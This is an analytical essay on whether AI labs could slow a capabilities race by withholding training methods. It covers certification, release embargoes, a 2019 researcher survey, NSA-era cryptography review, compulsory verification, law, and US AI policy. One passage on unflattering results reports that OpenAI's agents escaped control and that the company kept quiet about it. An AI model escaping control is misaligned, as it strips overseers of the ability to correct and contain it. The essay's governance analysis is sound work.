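**Outside checking** is the most useful sign that a claimed result is sound, provided the company can't control the verdict. OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text, which helped others compare themselves with OpenAI but left OpenAI's own scores unchecked. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects without inside information that METR has already seen similar scores for Anthropic's models in the unredacted version of a report on the company. If he is right, Anthropic could ask METR to confirm the numbers and publish them without revealing anything about its methods.

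Anthropic's silence on perplexity may have a legal explanation, so it doesn't prove a commercial motive. thezvi points out that the company is in a quiet period after its share sale until 14 December, and that American securities law makes new disclosures risky during that time. Investors could also ask why the figures weren't in its filing. What Anthropic publishes after that date will be a fairer test of its motives. OpenAI is freer to publish such figures because it has postponed its own share sale.

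A laboratory that sets a release date expects its reason for secrecy to expire, but the date alone doesn't reveal that reason. A company might choose a six-month embargo, like the one reported at DeepMind, because a method loses most of its commercial value by then. The date is more informative when the laboratory explains it. If a laboratory says it is giving software companies time to repair a flaw, it should release the details once they have done so, even if the details are still commercially valuable.

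**Unflattering results** are hard for outsiders to count because they have to discover what a company left out, which they sometimes do. Independent researchers found further incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped control, and said the company had known about them and kept quiet, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Reports from OpenAI and outside researchers also showed that the attack on Hugging Face was larger and more severe than first reported. Describing such incidents would help other labs protect themselves and would seldom reveal a training method, so a wish to slow rivals can't easily explain the silence, although a company might have had security or legal reasons for it.

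The perplexity figures pass this test a little better. They show that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years, which is unflattering to the company. But OpenAI published them after its pretraining had improved sharply.

A disclosure is more credible when making it hurts the speaker, and people disagree about how much publishing the perplexity figures hurt OpenAI. thezvi thanks the company for making a real sacrifice. Calvin argues that its willingness to publish shows the numbers can't be very sensitive. Both may be partly right, since OpenAI revealed its progress to rivals but also advertised that its latest models were much better than its earlier ones.

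A binding limit would restrict the leader more than its rivals. If the companies agreed to stop at 0.70, Microsoft's model, at 0.819, could still improve by about 0.12, while OpenAI's, at 0.76, could improve by only 0.06. OpenAI would lose its lead on this measure if everyone reached the limit. That makes the proposal look more sincere than a call for rivals alone to hold back, but OpenAI hasn't named a limit or committed to stopping at one if the others don't.

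Anthropic's six-week delay is a clearer sacrifice. It equals about a fifth of the lead over Chinese laboratories, which ChinaTalk estimated at six to seven months. But smaller experiments continued and, according to UA.News, will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the news could lower the share price but not reduce the $81.3 billion it had already raised.

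OpenAI's decision to delay its share sale until 2027 could be another cost. Altman cited safety concerns, according to WYSO. The delay leaves the company without the money for longer, but also gives it another year without scrutiny from public investors. Market conditions can also give a company reasons to wait, so the delay is weaker evidence of concern about safety than slowing a training run.

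An observer could apply these signs together to the one-third method. A laboratory that wanted to slow the race would let independent reviewers test the method, deposit it with a release date, report the model sizes at which the saving disappeared, and keep the method out of its own next frontier model for a time. The last step would be the most persuasive, because the laboratory would give up the advantage that makes the method worth hiding. A laboratory that took only the first three steps might still be sincere, but a company protecting its profits could do the same.

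## Whether a common rule would hold

A laboratory that keeps its method secret delays its rivals only if every other group that finds the same method also keeps it secret. Under a common rule, all of them would show their methods to reviewers, publish only the certified result, and leave a sealed copy of the method for the journal to open after six or twelve months. Nobody could compel most of these groups to take part, so each would follow the rule only as long as it preferred doing so to publishing in full or publishing nothing.

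### Who would gain and who would lose

Frontier labs already profit from withholding their methods, so the rule would require the least change from them. It would subject their claims to an outside check, which is a modest burden, and set a date on which competitors could read their methods, which is a larger one. The labs might well support the part of the rule that allows secrecy but lobby against the requirement to deposit their methods.

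Academics would lose more. A doctoral student needs papers that other people cite and build on, and few researchers will build on a method they can't read. A certificate would look good on a job application, but it would not attract collaborators or show a hiring committee how the student thinks.

Open-weight developers, the companies that let anyone download their models' weights, use publication to attract users and staff. When a method becomes popular, outside engineers write software for it and find its bugs, and job applicants already know how it works. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing and that it helped attract talented people. The rule would deprive DeepSeek of these benefits, and the resulting delay would mostly protect American companies that are already ahead.

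Everyone would benefit from a slower race, including groups that ignored the rule. The rule would mainly burden academics and open-weight developers, who have the least to gain from secrecy and can post a preprint in an afternoon.

### One preprint is enough

Suppose ten groups each find the one-third method within a year. If nine keep it secret and one posts a preprint, every rival can read the method. The nine groups that kept it secret give up credit for finding it and barely delay their rivals.

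A group that expects another to publish may not hold back itself. As an invented example, suppose ten groups each value publishing at 1 point and a year's delay at 5 points, but the delay happens only if all ten hold back. A group should then hold back only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the other nine will. If each of the nine is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 39 percent, and the group should hold back too. If each is 80 percent likely, the chance is 13 percent, and the group should publish. A small loss of trust can therefore make even careful groups give up on holding back.

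Certification reduces what a group loses by holding back. If a certified bare result is worth 0.8 points, the loss is only 0.2, and a 4 percent chance that the others will hold back too is enough to justify restraint. But a group that sees no value in delay still gets 1 point for publishing and 0.8 for a certificate, so it publishes. Joliot's team was more or less in this position in 1939, and DeepSeek probably was when it released R1.

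### What researchers said in 2019

Conferences and journals could enforce the rule only if the people who write and review papers accepted it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of machine-learning researchers about publication, conducted in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey.

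One survey question was whether companies, governments and universities should practise pre-publication review, described as a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing. Twenty percent of respondents strongly agreed and 39 percent somewhat agreed. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority.

Another question showed each person three of seven parts of a research project and asked how openly researchers should share them. 84 percent said researchers must share a high-level description of the methods every time, which was the strictest answer. Only 22 percent said the same of the trained model. Respondents also thought researchers should almost always share a detailed description of the methods, and should be encouraged but not required to share code and training data.

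These answers suggest that many researchers would not accept certified bare results. If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 43 percent of researchers wanted both pre-publication review and a description of the methods in every paper. They could accept a journal that withheld a model's weights or even its code, but a certified bare result leaves out the methods, which they most wanted to see. The review question was also about ethics in general and did not mention slowing down competitors.

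The survey is seven years old and predates ChatGPT, reasoning models and the current alarm about AI agents. A larger survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues in 2023 found that about 70 percent wanted safety research to have more priority, close to the 68 percent in 2019. But a researcher can want more safety research without wanting to hide capability methods. Respondents to the 2019 survey were more likely to work in universities than non-respondents, although Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on sharing.

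The survey is more helpful on who should run such a scheme. Respondents rated how much they trusted different organisations to shape AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, while the American military scored 0.73 among respondents who worked in the United States. An international scientific body would therefore have started with much more goodwill than a security agency.

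### A black market in rejected research

Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) raises the objection that strict publication rules might drive risky work underground, into a "black market" for research. Authors whose papers a journal rejected as too dangerous could circulate them in other ways, and the work could become more dangerous because mainstream researchers would no longer criticise it.

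The institute doubts that this would happen often. Most people able to do such research work for universities or companies and need papers in reputable venues to advance their careers, so they gain little by releasing it elsewhere. It adds that publication in a respected journal brings dangerous work more attention and makes readers less suspicious of it.

The reply about careers is weaker in AI than in most sciences. DeepSeek first released the R1 paper as a preprint, and it made the company famous within days. A conference can reject a paper, as NeurIPS did with four in 2020 on ethical grounds, but it can't stop the authors from posting it online. For the most valuable methods, the underground market will more likely consist of job offers. An engineer who has learned the one-third method can take it to a competitor for a higher salary without publishing it.

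The institute also suggests a way to score risky papers. Reviewers rate the likelihood of each listed risk from 0 to 5, multiply it by a weight for the risk's seriousness, and add up the results. A paper rated 3 on a risk weighted 10 and 2 on a risk weighted 5 scores 40. If one conference restricts papers above 30 and another only those above 50, the authors will submit to the second, so the rule would have to be the same everywhere. The institute would also publish a list of rejected papers with the reasons, to expose bias. For capability research, however, rivals would learn from the list which ideas were worth pursuing.

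### When cryptographers sent papers to the NSA

American cryptographers tried a voluntary rule in the 1980s. The National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that university research would teach other countries to make better codes. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send the agency their cryptography papers before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes or deletions, and an author who disagreed could appeal to an advisory committee. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the agency's advice.

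One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had briefly placed a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device. Some researchers later sent in their papers, while others ignored the scheme.

Its weakness became obvious in 1989. Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, who posted it to an internet discussion group. Merkle presented the work at a conference the following year.

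The NSA scheme faded as cryptography spread beyond the small group that had agreed to it. By the 1990s, researchers in many countries were publishing, companies wanted encryption for their products, and the American government was relying on export controls instead. AI research is already more international than cryptography was in 1981. However, a journal could offer AI authors credit in return for withholding their methods, whereas the NSA offered cryptographers nothing.

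### A compulsory version

Scher examines how governments could enforce limits on research under an international agreement to halt development of superintelligent AI. They would ban research likely to advance the frontier and monitor similar work, though Scher leaves open exactly what they should ban. Organisations with the skill and money to break the ban would have to declare themselves to a verification authority, perhaps a technical body with staff from several signatory countries.

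These organisations would register their plans before starting monitored research and submit the results to inspectors, who might use automated classifiers, before publishing them. This is stricter than a publication rule, which would let a laboratory with a certified bare result use its secret method. The agreement would make it illegal for the laboratory to develop the method at all.

Inspectors would also need to find research that nobody submitted. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and suggests paying whistleblowers. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inside declared companies, an AI system could read all the code and report only whether it broke the rules, without showing inspectors trade secrets.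 Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research was under way. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the company's declared work didn't explain, and check large training runs for unfamiliar methods.

A journal could borrow some of these ideas. If a member of a voluntary scheme suddenly trained much better models without submitting a method, the other members would have reason to ask why, but they would have no right to search its computers.

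Scher admits that small experiments would be very hard to find. An earlier study found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ operations. That much computation costs about $1,400 at the rental price assumed earlier for reruns. Testing an idea at full scale needs far more chips and is easier to notice, but a small team could find a promising method and post it without an inspector noticing.

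Scher estimates that inspectors would have to watch perhaps tens of thousands of people, which is manageable for now. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and copies of a program would be much harder to track than people. Secret data centres would then be the greatest danger, because they could do the research without human experts. Scher also warns that governments could use the same powers for surveillance or political repression, and is unsure how well verification would work.

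Criminal penalties would still deter most people. Scher guesses that they would cut work on frontier AI to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A voluntary rule has no comparable deterrent. Scher thinks that if frontier labs neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would have only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the labs. That would help at first, but many methods are small ideas that are hard to protect for long.

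### What the law allows

American law lets a journal or company withhold research but makes it hard for the government to force them to. The First Amendment's protection of free speech restricts the government, not private publishers. A journal may print a result without its method, and a company may require its employees by contract to keep research secret.

Congress has allowed some compulsory secrecy. As Scher notes, the Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop publication of patent applications that could harm national security. Neither law fits a training method well, because the first covers nuclear weapons and a laboratory can avoid the second by not applying for a patent.

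Courts have been wary of orders that stop publication in advance. In 1979, a federal judge did bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. Twenty years later, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without a licence. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the courts never fully settled the question. A law that made researchers submit AI papers to a censor would almost certainly face a similar challenge.

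Government policy also favours open research. In 1985 President Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-189, that required agencies to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify it if national security required control. American export rules likewise exempt research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. But researchers can lose that exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. If the technology was on the control list, a university that joined the secrecy scheme might then need a licence before a foreign student could work on the method or a foreign reviewer could read it.

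China's draft export controls could have a similar effect. They cover 23 AI technologies and exempt those that developers have already made public in papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A Chinese company could therefore share a published method freely but might need permission to send a listed method it had kept secret to a journal's reviewers abroad. This would give companies a reason to publish their methods, which a common rule is meant to discourage. It would also make secret Chinese methods the hardest for an international panel of reviewers to see, although these are the ones it would most need to check.

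Rivals who agree on a common rule risk breaking competition law. American courts usually weigh an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition, and there is no general exception for safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. In 1986, it ruled against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to give insurers their patients' X-rays and said the refusal protected the quality of care. European regulators fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

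A pact in which the richest AI companies agreed to hide their methods from everyone else could look much like these cases, especially to a small company that wanted the methods. A journal that set the rule independently and applied it equally to all authors would be safer. The companies could also ask the US Justice Department for its view beforehand, or ask Congress for an exemption.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

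On 29 September 2026, the heads or founders of AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord sets out four layers of control, quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, and none concerns the publication of research.

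The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and could discuss publication at those meetings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no government certification. Even so, Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might be able to punish companies that break their public promises. The same could apply to a laboratory that publicly promised to deposit its methods and then didn't.

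Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills and mentions no rule on publishing research in any of them. The official summary of a fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by Sanders and Casar, does not mention one either.

| Measure | Main requirements | Closest it comes to research methods |
|---|---|---|
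| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Regular meetings on safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of advanced models by independent organisations | The July version made companies publish information about their models |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | Independent organisations examine the models |
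| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and safety standards | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new agency has rules | Up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban or the pause |

The SAFE AI Act could do most for certification, because its evaluators would already be inside the companies. A limit on what goes into a model could also cover a more efficient training method. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than either secrecy period considered here.

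Other proposals favour more disclosure. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. An earlier federal draft would have overridden it, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. A laboratory whose saving came from better data might therefore have to reveal a little about that data, whatever its agreement with a journal.

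### A testing centre that has stopped publishing

The obvious American candidate to certify results is the Commerce Department's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 the centre had agreements to test unreleased models from all five major American laboratories and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its staff have the necessary skills and include Paul Christiano, who argued in 2023 for sharing information about what models can do.

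In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the centre kept testing models for the government, and that some officials saw the order as an attempt by the national cyber director and his allies to gain more say over model testing. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

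The halt is not complete, because a private partner can still publish work done with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 models on them and released its findings in October. Such findings do not replace the centre's own verdict on a company's model.

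This is a serious weakness in a certifier. The centre could still examine the one-third method thoroughly, but readers would learn nothing if officials kept the verdict secret. Even if publication resumed, readers would wonder whether the White House had held back an unwelcome finding. A company on bad terms with the government would also hesitate to hand over its most valuable method. Anthropic has particular reason to hesitate. In April the White House forced out the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for the company.

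The British AI Security Institute looks stronger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute with finding flaws in their models. Neither body can force a company to act on its findings. British officials could host a secure reading room for a journal, but American companies would then have to send their secrets abroad, and Chinese companies would have little reason to trust either government.
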